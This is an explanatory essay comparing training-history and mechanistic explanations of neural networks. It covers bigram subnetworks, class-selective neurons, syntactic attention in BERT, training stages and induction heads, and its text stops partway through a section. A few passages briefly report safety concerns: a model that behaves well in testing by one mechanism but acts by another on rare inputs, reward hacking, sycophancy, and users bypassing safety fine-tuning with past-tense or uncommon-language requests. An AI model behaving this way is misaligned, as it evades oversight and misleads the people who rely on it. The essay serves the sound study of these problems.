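# Explaining a model by how it was trained, and why summaries of training miss anomalous behaviour

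## Two ways to explain a trained model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose a task, data and a procedure that adjusts the numbers to improve performance on the task, rather than setting them by hand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

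Researchers can try to explain a trained network's behaviour in two ways. They can study its history, meaning the data, the task and the changes that produced it, or they can study the finished network and work out what its parameters compute on a given input. Some combine the two by watching training to explain the finished model. Researchers disagree about how much each approach can explain, especially when the behaviour is rare and unintended.

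### How training produces a model

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, also called parameters. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, typically has billions of them. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

Training needs a measure of error, which researchers call the loss. The usual one for language models is the cross-entropy loss:

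$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the text, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. If the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum. If the model gave it 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens in the text.

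Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. Each step takes a batch of text, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss on that batch, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. The update is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$, where $\theta$ is the weights and $\eta$ is the step size. A training run starts from random weights and repeats this step many thousands of times. The training trajectory is the sequence of weights over the whole run, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment in it.

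Developers usually train a language model in several phases, all of which change the same weights. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a collection of text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to users' requests. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely.

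### What is inside a model

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, change with each input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token starts out as a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer adds more vectors to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel that carries information between layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

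A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the property, and that changing the activation change the associated behaviour. Single neurons often fail as features because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the best-known example, the induction circuit, two attention heads work together to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. This lets a model complete a name that has already appeared in the text.

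### Why "Obama" follows "Barack"

Given the word "Barack", a language model will very probably continue with "Obama". There are two good answers to the question why.

One answer is that the training text contains this first name followed by "Obama" a great many times. Each time, shifting probability towards "Obama" lowers the loss, so gradient descent made that shift. This is a training-level explanation, which explains a model's behaviour by its data, its objective or the course of its training.

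The other way to explain a model is a mechanistic explanation, which cites only the computation that the weights perform and the inputs they receive. Elhage and colleagues begin with the simplest possible transformer, one with no layers. A matrix $W_E$ turns the current token into a vector, and a matrix $W_U$ turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. The whole model is the product $W_U W_E$, which amounts to a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, and the entry for "Barack" and "Obama" is high. Since no earlier token can affect the output, the best such a model can do is reproduce bigram statistics, which are how often each token follows each other token. In a transformer with layers, the same product remains as a direct path from input to output that bypasses the layers. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this path often helps to store pairs that no general rule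 of grammar would supply, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

The models in that work were very small, with at most two layers and no MLPs. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for word-pair prediction in models of up to a billion weights. They froze a trained model and learned a mask over its weights so that the weights it kept would imitate bigram statistics on their own, with a penalty for each weight kept. In Pythia 1B, with a mask that kept only 0.17% of the weights outside the embedding matrices, the model's token-by-token errors correlated at 0.96 with those of a true bigram table. Most of the weights kept were in MLPs, with the largest share in the first layer's MLP.

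A search of this kind can succeed by accident. Chang and Bergen found fairly good bigram masks even in networks with random weights, especially when they supplied trained embeddings. But when they removed the bigram weights from a fully trained model and kept everything else, its predictions became drastically worse, which is evidence against an accident. They measured word pairs in aggregate, so we can only infer that this particular pair depends on the first layer as well as on the direct path. The inference is reasonable because their masks left the embedding matrices, and therefore the direct path, in place.

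The two answers are compatible. Training explains how the weights came to favour "Obama", and the weights explain how the model produces the word when it runs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr that accommodates both. Marr distinguished between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the algorithm's physical implementation. An account of the training objective belongs to the level of goals, and a mechanistic account mainly to the level of algorithms.

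Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that a mechanistic account is right only if its steps match the model's intermediate activations, layer by layer. Matching the model's outputs is not enough. A table of word-pair counts might predict "Obama" after "Barack" every time the model does, but it would still be a false account of the model if the weights produced "Obama" in some other way.

### What each answer predicts

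The difference between the two answers matters when conditions change, because a researcher can use the training-level answer to predict the behaviour of models whose internals nobody has examined. A second model trained on similar text will also complete the name, but one trained only on text from before 1950 will not. Any model will do worse with people its training text seldom mentions.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) took this kind of prediction much further. They reasoned from the training task that a language model should be more accurate when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. One test used a cipher that shifts every letter by thirteen places. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was improbable.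 Newer models may well decode both kinds, but McCoy and colleagues claimed only that improbable answers are harder, and they derived that claim without access to any model's weights. They do not expect this approach to explain every property of a model.

A mechanistic answer supports predictions about interventions on one particular model. According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), when a model completes a factual sentence, its early and middle layers add related information to the representation of the subject, and attention then extracts the one attribute that the sentence calls for. If that is right, blocking attention to the subject's position should suppress the extraction, a prediction that no one could have made by counting training sentences. The intervention did so dramatically. Blocking attention to the other words had a similar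 effect, which makes sense if those words determine which attribute to extract.

A training-level explanation sometimes doesn't settle what a model will do in a particular case. Suppose a prompt mentions a baker named Barack Levy and later breaks off after "Barack". The training text contains "Barack Obama" many times, but it also contains countless passages that repeat a name given earlier, so it supports both "Obama" and "Levy". *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) studied a similar conflict with capital cities, where the prompt supplied one answer and the model had memorised another. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer. The study then examined individual attention heads to find which promoted the memorised capital and which promoted the one in the prompt. Someone who has found such heads can try to predict which answer the model will give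 on a new prompt, and can test the prediction by strengthening or weakening a head.

### Three kinds of training-level explanation

People use "explained by its training" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

A recipe explanation describes the data, objective and architecture used to train a model. McCoy and colleagues explain models this way, with Internet text as the data, next-word prediction as the objective and a transformer as the architecture. The recipe explanation for why a model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" is that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in Internet text and the objective rewards predicting it. This explanation doesn't refer to dates or individual documents.

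A description of the trajectory states what the model learned and when. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) compared the predictions of language models during training with frequency tables from the training text. The predictions first moved towards the frequencies of single words, then towards those of word pairs, and finally away from both as the models came to use more context. Such a model might first follow "Barack" with some very common word, then always with "Obama", and only later with whatever surname the passage requires.

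A description of training can differ depending on whether it tracks the model's outputs or its weights. In Pythia 1B, Chang and Bergen found that the bigram subnetwork reached its best form around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the model's outputs had most resembled word-pair statistics. The subnetwork was still there at the last checkpoint, step 143,000, though by then it took more weights to imitate the statistics equally well. A description based only on outputs would treat word-pair prediction as a passing phase, even though it persisted in the weights as later abilities developed around it.

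Attributing a behaviour to particular examples means claiming, for instance, that certain training texts raised the probability of "Obama" after "Barack", and that the probability would have been lower if training had given those texts less weight. This can be hard to establish even when the recipe explanation is correct, because if a hundred thousand documents contain the full name, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Barez and colleagues do not class attribution as a mechanistic method, because it traces a behaviour to the data without explaining the computation in between. They add that researchers increasingly combine attribution with mechanistic methods, analysing the model's internals to guess where a behaviour came from and then searching the training data to check.

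### Anomalous behaviour

Much of the interest in these distinctions comes from behaviour that departs from a model's normal way of working. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on the theory of AI safety, the test for such behaviour is how the model handles an input. How odd the input looks is beside the point. Anomalous behaviour, in this sense, is behaviour produced by a different mechanism from the one that explains the model's usual behaviour. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the proposal to flag an output when it arises in that way. (The essay contrasts mechanistic explanations with "teleological" ones, which cite what a system was selected for or aims at and leave out how it produces the behaviour.)

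Suppose that a model normally produces "Obama" after "Barack" from the stored word pair. If it does the same at the end of a line of random words, the output is not anomalous, even though the input looks very strange. In an ordinary news paragraph, the model may instead produce "Obama" through an induction circuit that copies the surname from an earlier sentence. That output is anomalous relative to the stored pair, although it is harmless and unnoticeable to a reader. ARC lists other such pairs of mechanisms. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because the model represents the character as someone who would not know it. Safety researchers worry about higher-stakes cases with the same structure, in which a model behaves acceptably throughout testing by one mechanism but acts by another on some rare input.

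The two kinds of explanation conflict over three questions. Does an account of a model's training determine what the model will do on inputs that were rare or absent in its training data? Does unwanted behaviour that is still emerging show up in summary measures such as average loss, which reduce a checkpoint's behaviour over many inputs to one number? And can researchers follow a single learned pattern across checkpoints while the weights and activations that carry it keep changing?

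## The case for explaining a model by its training history

Most researchers who study the inside of language models work on finished ones. Naomi Saphra, who studies how models change during training, criticised this in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. Interpretability is research on what happens inside models, and Saphra used "creationism" for methods that look at a model's final state and ignore how it got there. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she distinguished how a model works from why it works that way. She said that most of her colleagues study the "how", but that anyone who wants to predict a model's future behaviour needs to know the "why".

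Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), including Saphra, extended the complaint to AI research in general in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Film crews "fix it in post" when they leave a problem for post-production. AI developers do something similar when they fine-tune or filter away a trained model's fault without asking how it arose. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias unchanged.

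### The argument from evolution

Saphra's main argument is an analogy with biology. *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes an African bird whose eggs carry patterns unique to each individual. Another bird, the cuckoo finch, lays its eggs in the prinia's nest. Helping the prinia recognise its own eggs is a better explanation for the patterns than camouflage, which European naturalists had assumed. Examining the egg more closely would not have revealed this. Ornithologists compared species and found that the cuckoo finch's favourite hosts have more individual markings than other birds. They also found more elaborate eggs on continents where such parasites have a long history. When a host species spread to an island without parasites, its eggs lost their markings over the generations.

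Saphra argues that a trained network may contain structures whose role is just as hard to infer from the finished network. Some may be vestigial, left over from an earlier stage like the human tailbone. Others may be side effects of training that were never useful. Structures can also depend on one another, as a complex eye depends on earlier light sensing, or compete, as smell and vision do in some animals.

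Researchers usually test a striking structure in a finished model by ablation, which means switching the structure off and measuring what gets worse. Saphra thinks this test can mislead in both directions. Suppose a group of attention heads does useful work early in training, and the model later develops a better method. By then the rest of the network may have learned to cancel the heads' output. Switching the heads off upsets the cancellation and performance falls, even though the model no longer uses them. Ablation can also make a structure look irrelevant because it is useless in the finished model, even though the model could not have reached its final solution without it, much as webbing for gliding might precede wings.

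She proposes that researchers repeat whatever analysis they run on the final checkpoint on several earlier ones, which are available in public collections of models such as Pythia and MultiBERTs. The random weights at the start of training are also a useful comparison. Biderman and colleagues point out that two popular tools, sparse autoencoders (which split activations into candidate features) and saliency maps (which mark the parts of an input that seem to matter), produce plausible interpretations even of untrained networks.

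Saphra acknowledges that gradient descent is not literally evolution. The analogy provides hypotheses about networks, but experiments are needed to test whether real networks contain vestiges. Her side of the debate relies on two cases in particular.

### Class-selective neurons

The first case comes from networks that sort photographs into classes such as "cat" or "truck". Many of their neurons respond strongly to one class and weakly to the rest. These neurons looked like an ideal place to start interpreting the networks, because a researcher could label each one with a word.

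Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need them. They scored each neuron with a selectivity index:

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, $\mu_{-max}$ is its average activation for all the other classes, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The index ranges from 0, for a neuron that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one. Leavitt and Morcos added the network's average index, multiplied by $-\alpha$, to the training loss, so that a negative $\alpha$ penalised selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ rewarded it. This let them test what happens to a network that never learns much selectivity, which ablating a finished network cannot show.

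Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a small version of a standard photograph collection, with twenty random seeds per setting. With selectivity neither penalized nor rewarded, the network reached an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. A penalty with $\alpha = -1$ lowered selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. Selectivity could fall to 0.12 before accuracy returned to its original level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting, and by $\alpha = 5$ accuracy had fallen to about 25%. To check whether the penalty had only spread selectivity over combinations of neurons, they searched for the most selective combinations and found less selectivity there too.

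Penalizing selectivity did not improve the other two networks, but it did them little harm. A ResNet20 trained on a different set of images lost only about 2% accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of twenty. The word "harmful" in the title therefore applies to only one of the three networks, though selectivity was "largely unnecessary" in all of them.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) examines why a network would learn selectivity it doesn't need. The study tracked selectivity in a larger network, ResNet-50, as it trained on the full ImageNet collection for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose steeply throughout the network during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers, it then fell within a few epochs to a lower level and stayed there. In the last block of layers,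 close to the output, it stayed high.

Next they strongly penalised selectivity in the early and middle layers ($\alpha = -20$) and varied when the penalty began. A penalty applied from the start lowered accuracy for the rest of training, but one that began after the first epoch, or at any later point up to the fifth, made hardly any difference. Ranadive and colleagues concluded that the selective neurons in these layers are left over from a brief period in which the network needs them. They suspect that the network, which behaves almost like a linear function at first, uses these neurons as a crude shortcut, but they do not know how the shortcut helps later learning. The early period is not decisive, because the network slowly recovered over twenty or more epochs when they lifted the penalty after the first few.

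A mild penalty on selectivity throughout training helped one network, a severe penalty from the start harmed another, and at $\alpha = -1$ ResNet-50 barely changed. Biderman and colleagues go further than these experiments support when they combine the results into a single account in which selective neurons damaged performance and turned out to be leftovers. Saphra's statement to Quanta Magazine that preventing such neurons improves performance also goes too far. Earlier ablations of finished networks had already suggested that these neurons were dispensable, so that finding did not require training history. Training history was needed to show that they were useful in the first epoch, which no test on the finished network could have revealed. The case is good evidence for Saphra's webbing scenario, although it comes from image classifiers, and Ranadive and colleagues caution that language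 models may differ.

### Syntactic attention structure

The second case is BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the grammatical neighbours of "nests" are its verb, "builds", and its adjective, "ugly". Trained BERT models tend to have one attention head that links objects to their verbs, another that links adjectives to their nouns, and so on. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) call this specialisation syntactic attention structure in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*.

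To measure it, they chose the best head for each grammatical relation. They treated the word that shared the most attention with a given word as the head's prediction of that word's grammatical partner, and the score is the fraction of correct predictions. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". A model is right about a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so random guessing would score 50%.

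Two teams had reported the structure in 2019. One observed it in a finished model, and the other found that removing the specialised heads did more damage than removing others. Both findings are compatible with the structure being a vestige that the rest of the network has learned to work around. Chen and colleagues compared 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seed, and found no correlation between the amount of syntactic attention and either the loss or the BLiMP score. Saphra responds that random seeds may not vary the structure enough for a difference in behaviour to show.

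The team followed three models through training. The loss fell steeply between roughly 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of this drop, the attention score jumped and then levelled off, and immediately afterwards BLiMP accuracy began to climb sharply. In every run, the structure appeared before the ability.

One event can precede another without causing it, so Chen and colleagues trained further models with an altered loss:

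$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for filling in hidden words. $D(x_i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention that any head places between $x_i$ and one of those words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises this attention and so suppresses the structure, while a negative $\lambda$ promotes it. The averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps were as follows.

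| Treatment of the structure | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the team promoted the structure, both it and the jump in grammar appeared earlier, and when they suppressed it, neither appeared. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier ablations, because the suppressed models had all of training to adapt and still did not catch up.

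Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, which is a little too strong. The suppressed models still chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with about 74% for ordinary models and 50% for guessing. The team acknowledges that a model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it would have learned, and that their penalty may act on something closely tied to the structure rather than on the structure itself. In their favour, the jump in grammatical ability still followed the structure's appearance whenever they changed its timing.

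The results for the promoted models may explain the missing correlation. These models had far more syntactic attention than ordinary models early in training, but the same final BLiMP score. Chen and colleagues think the structure only needs to reach some threshold before grammar improves. If all 25 finished models had passed it, we could learn little from the differences among them, and a researcher with only finished models might have wrongly dismissed the structure.

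The last row of the table shows competition, another item on Saphra's list. With the structure suppressed, the loss turned downwards early, at around 6,000 steps, which the team attributes to an alternative strategy that syntactic attention normally crowds out. Models suppressed for their first 3,000 steps did slightly better, though the advantage faded in longer runs. Models did worst when the team lifted the suppression during the early downturn. When the team lifted it later, the usual spike in syntactic attention never came.

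### What Saphra concedes

Both cases depended on experiments that changed the course of training. Saphra writes in *Interpretability Creationism* that causal claims require interventions, and that even claims based on observing training may need experimental confirmation. Biologists similarly study antibiotic resistance by exposing bacteria to antibiotics rather than waiting for exposure to occur naturally.

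The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, who is sympathetic to her approach, gives an example in *How a model got its weights* (2026). He and a co-author studied how small Pythia models learn that "lamb" means something different in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Certain attention heads began to attend to the disambiguating word at about the time the models began to tell the meanings apart. The timing could have been a coincidence, so the researchers switched those heads off at every checkpoint. This lowered performance only after the ability had appeared. The drop was partial, especially in larger models, where other heads seem to do similar work. Trott considers the developmental approach useful but "by no means a panacea".

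Saphra also concedes that some claims about a model don't require knowing its history. People knew that eyes see and hearts pump blood long before anyone knew about evolution. In the same way, she says, researchers can establish from a finished model that a neuron activates when some property is present, or that certain information is still accessible inside the model.

The claim that a model answered one strange prompt through an unusual internal mechanism is about a single computation by fixed weights. Training history might explain why the mechanism exists, but the argument from evolution doesn't show that this history would reveal when the model uses it.

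### The argument from generality

Biderman and colleagues also argue, without relying on vestiges, that a correct account of the training process applies to every model the process produces, whereas a mechanistic explanation describes one set of weights.

Proponents of explaining a model by its training history cite evidence that mechanistic details are often unstable. Researchers who followed circuits across checkpoints and model sizes found that the overall algorithm persisted while the neurons involved kept changing. A statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" may therefore be true of only one model at one point in training. Similarly, two sparse autoencoders can find different features when they start from different random values. Proponents argue that a science of AI should describe mechanisms at whatever level stays the same from run to run.

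That is a sensible standard for claims about language models in general, but a researcher who averages over random seeds treats the differences between them as noise, as Biderman and colleagues say explicitly. They also cite work in which models trained from different seeds developed different mechanisms and behaved differently on unusual inputs. Someone deciding whether to release a particular model may care most about the details that averaging removes. An account of how models learn may also not hold for languages other than English, because developers often train them on text that is at least 90% English.

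### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues propose judging progress in a science of training by three abilities, each harder than the one before. Researchers should first be able to predict a property of a model before its training run ends, and ideally before it begins. They should then be able to intervene when a run is heading toward a bad outcome. Eventually, they should be able to design a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance.

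Researchers can predict one quantity well, which is a model's final loss. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs, estimate it with reasonable accuracy from the model's size and computing budget. Beyond loss, prediction has advanced furthest for memorisation. The Pythia team predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise text it saw late in training. Their first experiments found no such effect, but later work with better methods confirmed it. Without training a large model, however, nobody can yet reliably say which passages it will memorise.

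There is less evidence about behaviour that matters to safety. A survey by Barez and colleagues, which shares several authors with the position paper, describes a method that uses small models to predict whether an ability will have appeared in models trained with up to four times more computation. Another method predicts reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people wanted, with a score of 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But Barez and colleagues warn that nearly all the evidence for early signs inside a model is retrospective, because researchers studied the finished mechanism first and then looked for its beginnings in saved checkpoints. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* describes a method for forecasting, before training, what a model will learn from preference data (examples that mark one answer as better than another). Goodfire says the method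 also identifies the groups of examples responsible, though this is a developer's account of its own product.

Developers have so far put only parts of a procedure for intervening in training into practice. In the full procedure that Barez and colleagues outline, developers monitor some quantity at each checkpoint. If it leaves a range set beforehand, they change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint, then check that the problem does not come back. Barez and colleagues know of no published system that does all this at scale. The closest, at least for fine-tuning, is the use of persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Researchers have used them to detect and limit unwanted changes of character during fine-tuning. The method needs access to the model's internals, so here the study of training already depends on the study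 of mechanisms.

Data filtering is the best example of design. In a project called Deep Ignorance, researchers removed text related to biological hazards before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The resulting models lacked the targeted knowledge, and fine-tuning could not easily restore it. Barez and colleagues class this as intervention, but it fits what Biderman and colleagues mean by design, because the researchers fixed the property before the run began. Leaving something out is probably the easy case, and even that can have side effects. In one study, deleting some people's personal information from the training data made a model memorise more of the information that remained about others.

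Giving a model a positive property is harder. Biderman and colleagues imagine a developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportion as in official employment statistics. Using the same proportions in the training images does not achieve this, and no known training method does.

They call these abilities only signs of understanding, because a researcher could predict a property by fitting a curve, or find a good training procedure by trying thousands, without knowing why either worked. So even scaling laws, their main success, show only that prediction is possible.

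### Objections and replies

Biderman and colleagues answer four objections. One, which many engineers would raise, is that large experiments, benchmarks and repairs after training are enough, given how quickly models have improved. They reply that such methods cannot anticipate failures, and that what works at one scale is a poor guide to the next. This describes the problem fairly but doesn't show that theory would solve it. The paper's history of aviation can support the engineers, because the Wright brothers flew with the help of wind-tunnel tables before anyone had a full theory of flight. Theory later made aviation predictable, but whether AI developers need such a theory now, or can manage with better measurements, remains open.

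A second group of critics thinks that networks are too complicated, or training too random, for any useful theory. Biderman and colleagues answer that a theory can be approximate, and that thermodynamics and genetics successfully use statistics to deal with random processes. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) also treats the question of how and why mechanisms form as a rich opportunity, and cites Saphra in support. Biderman and colleagues' reply refutes the claim that no theory is possible, but it is less reassuring about rare behaviour. Thermodynamics predicts the pressure of a gas but not where one molecule will go, and most of the regularities they list also describe aggregate behaviour.

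The third objection is that AI systems will do the research themselves, and nobody needs to follow it as long as the models improve. Biderman and colleagues reply that this confuses optimisation with understanding and would leave people with opaque models made by an opaque process. They are right about research nobody can follow, but an automated researcher could also run far more experiments like those of Chen and colleagues and write up the results for people to check. Biderman and colleagues give no reason to expect the opaque outcome instead, so this is the weakest of their four replies.

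The last objection, from people who work on safety, is that companies are releasing models now, so harm reduction cannot wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept this, and want the study of training to supplement existing safeguards. They add that many recurring failures are a direct result of fixing problems afterwards. For instance, further fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety fine-tuning, and users have bypassed it by putting a request in the past tense or in a less common language. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are training too, and that faults such as sycophancy arise mainly in those phases. The criticism therefore applies only to developers who suppress a behaviour without finding out why it developed.

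The examples show that patches are fragile, but researchers have to compare patches with prevention to show that prevention works better. Data filtering provides the clearest comparison. Filtered models resist attempts to restore dangerous knowledge, whereas methods that remove knowledge after training may only hide it. Filtering is well suited to knowledge because developers can often recognise the relevant documents in advance. Biderman and colleagues have no comparable result for a tendency such as deception, which may not come from any identifiable set of documents.

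## Summarising training as a sequence of stages

A training trajectory is far too large to be an explanation by itself. A model with 124 million weights that trains for a million steps takes on more than a hundred trillion weight values. Anyone explaining a model by its history has to compress the trajectory, usually into a short list of stages describing what the model learned and in what order.

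To find the stages, researchers choose a quantity, measure it at many checkpoints and look for when it changes. The quantity is nearly always an average over a set of inputs, so it describes the model's development on those inputs. To do this, researchers have compared models with simpler predictors, looked for attention heads that behave in a particular way, measured how far a network relies on a known algorithm, and examined how the loss varies around a model's weights.

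### Comparison with simple predictors

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from a body of text. A unigram model uses only each word's overall frequency, a bigram model uses the preceding word, and a 5-gram model uses the preceding four. These models are simple enough to understand completely, so a researcher can describe a language model in training by saying which of them it most resembles.

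In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models of 124 million weights, each with a different random seed and data order, and saved 222 checkpoints from each run. At every checkpoint, they calculated the loss on each of a million tokens from unseen text and correlated these losses with those of n-gram models. The language models were most similar to a unigram model at around step 1,000. Their similarity to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order.

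The early stages are easy to see in the models' output. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, they usually wrote coherent sentences.

Growing similarity to an n-gram model isn't enough to establish a stage. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* explains that the statistics of single words (unigrams) and word pairs (bigrams) overlap, so a model that learns only word frequencies also moves closer to the bigram statistics. The better evidence for a bigram stage is that models kept approaching the bigram statistics after they had started to move away from the unigram statistics.

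*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested whether other models follow the same order. It analysed 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, including two non-transformer designs, Mamba and RWKV. The peaks came in the same order in every family, although their timing varied. The evidence for Mamba and RWKV comes only from small models trained on about 2 billion tokens.

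The team also measured how much of a model's behaviour such simple statistics explain. They fitted a regression that predicted the log-probability a model gave to each word from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. Early in training, when frequency had the most influence, the regression explained between 86% and 98% of the variance. That share then fell sharply, though it stayed above half even in the largest models. It fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, late in training, as they began to do well on standard benchmarks. The n-gram summary therefore leaves out more of a model's behaviour as the model becomes more useful.

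The choice of words to average also matters. Michaelov and colleagues used sentences in which only the first word had a capital letter, so "Obama" after "Barack" could not have been among their test words. They also excluded any sentence that a classifier gave more than a 10% chance of being toxic. These choices are reasonable for a general account of learning, but the resulting stages describe how models learn to predict ordinary, inoffensive English prose.

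Although the average loss changes smoothly, Chang and colleagues found that the loss on a single token in its context often jumped up or down, and that models learned some tokens and later partly forgot them. These patterns were surprisingly consistent across runs. A token's learning curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another than to 99.93% of the curves for other tokens. Biderman and colleagues cite work that found similar hidden jumps by splitting the loss by skill.

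*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) examines why models learn in this order, using an artificial language whose statistics the researchers can calculate exactly. Early in training, the transformer used only statistics of two or three neighbouring tokens, and only its first layers were active. Later, its middle layers came to represent the deepest level of the language's hidden structure. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may itself determine the order, which would explain why such different designs go through the same stages.

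Researchers can use this method without knowing a model's mechanisms, but they won't learn about those mechanisms from it. For example, a summary based on outputs would miss the bigram subnetwork that Chang and Bergen found in the fully trained Pythia 1B.

### Induction heads

In some stages, a model forms a mechanism that researchers already understand. The best-studied one is the induction circuit, which completes a pattern that has appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Barack Levy" and later repeats "Barack". At the position of "Levy", an attention head in an early layer has recorded that the preceding token was "Barack". At the second "Barack", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to the position with that record and raises the probability of "Levy". Because the induction head uses the earlier head's output, an ordinary transformer needs at least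 two layers to form the circuit.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for such heads in 34 transformers during training. They tested each head on random tokens followed by the same tokens again, where copying is the only way to predict anything. A common version of the score, for a sequence of $s$ tokens and its repetition, is

$$\text{prefix matching} = \frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

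Here $A_{j,k}$ is the head's attention from position $j$ to position $k$. Position $s+i$ holds the second copy of token $i$, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first copy. A perfect induction head would score 1.

They also measured in-context learning, which they defined as how much a model's predictions improve as it processes more of a text. They scored it as the difference between the average loss on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, from less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) to about 0.4. It then stayed there regardless of the model's size. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the training loss showed a small bump, the only interruption in its steadily slowing decline. One-layer models had no bump, no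 induction heads and little in-context learning.

The bump is an average of gains and losses. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning. To test this, they modified the transformer so that a single layer could implement the copying rule. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. They also switched off heads in small trained models and found that almost all in-context learning in those without MLPs depended on induction heads. For their largest models, they had only correlations, from about 15 checkpoints per run.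 They warned that some other change, such as a new ability to combine layers, might have produced both the heads and the improvement in in-context learning.

#### How much depends on the heads

In much of the later work, "in-context learning" instead means the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a capable model answers "Cairo". It can't get this answer by copying, because "Cairo" doesn't appear in the prompt.

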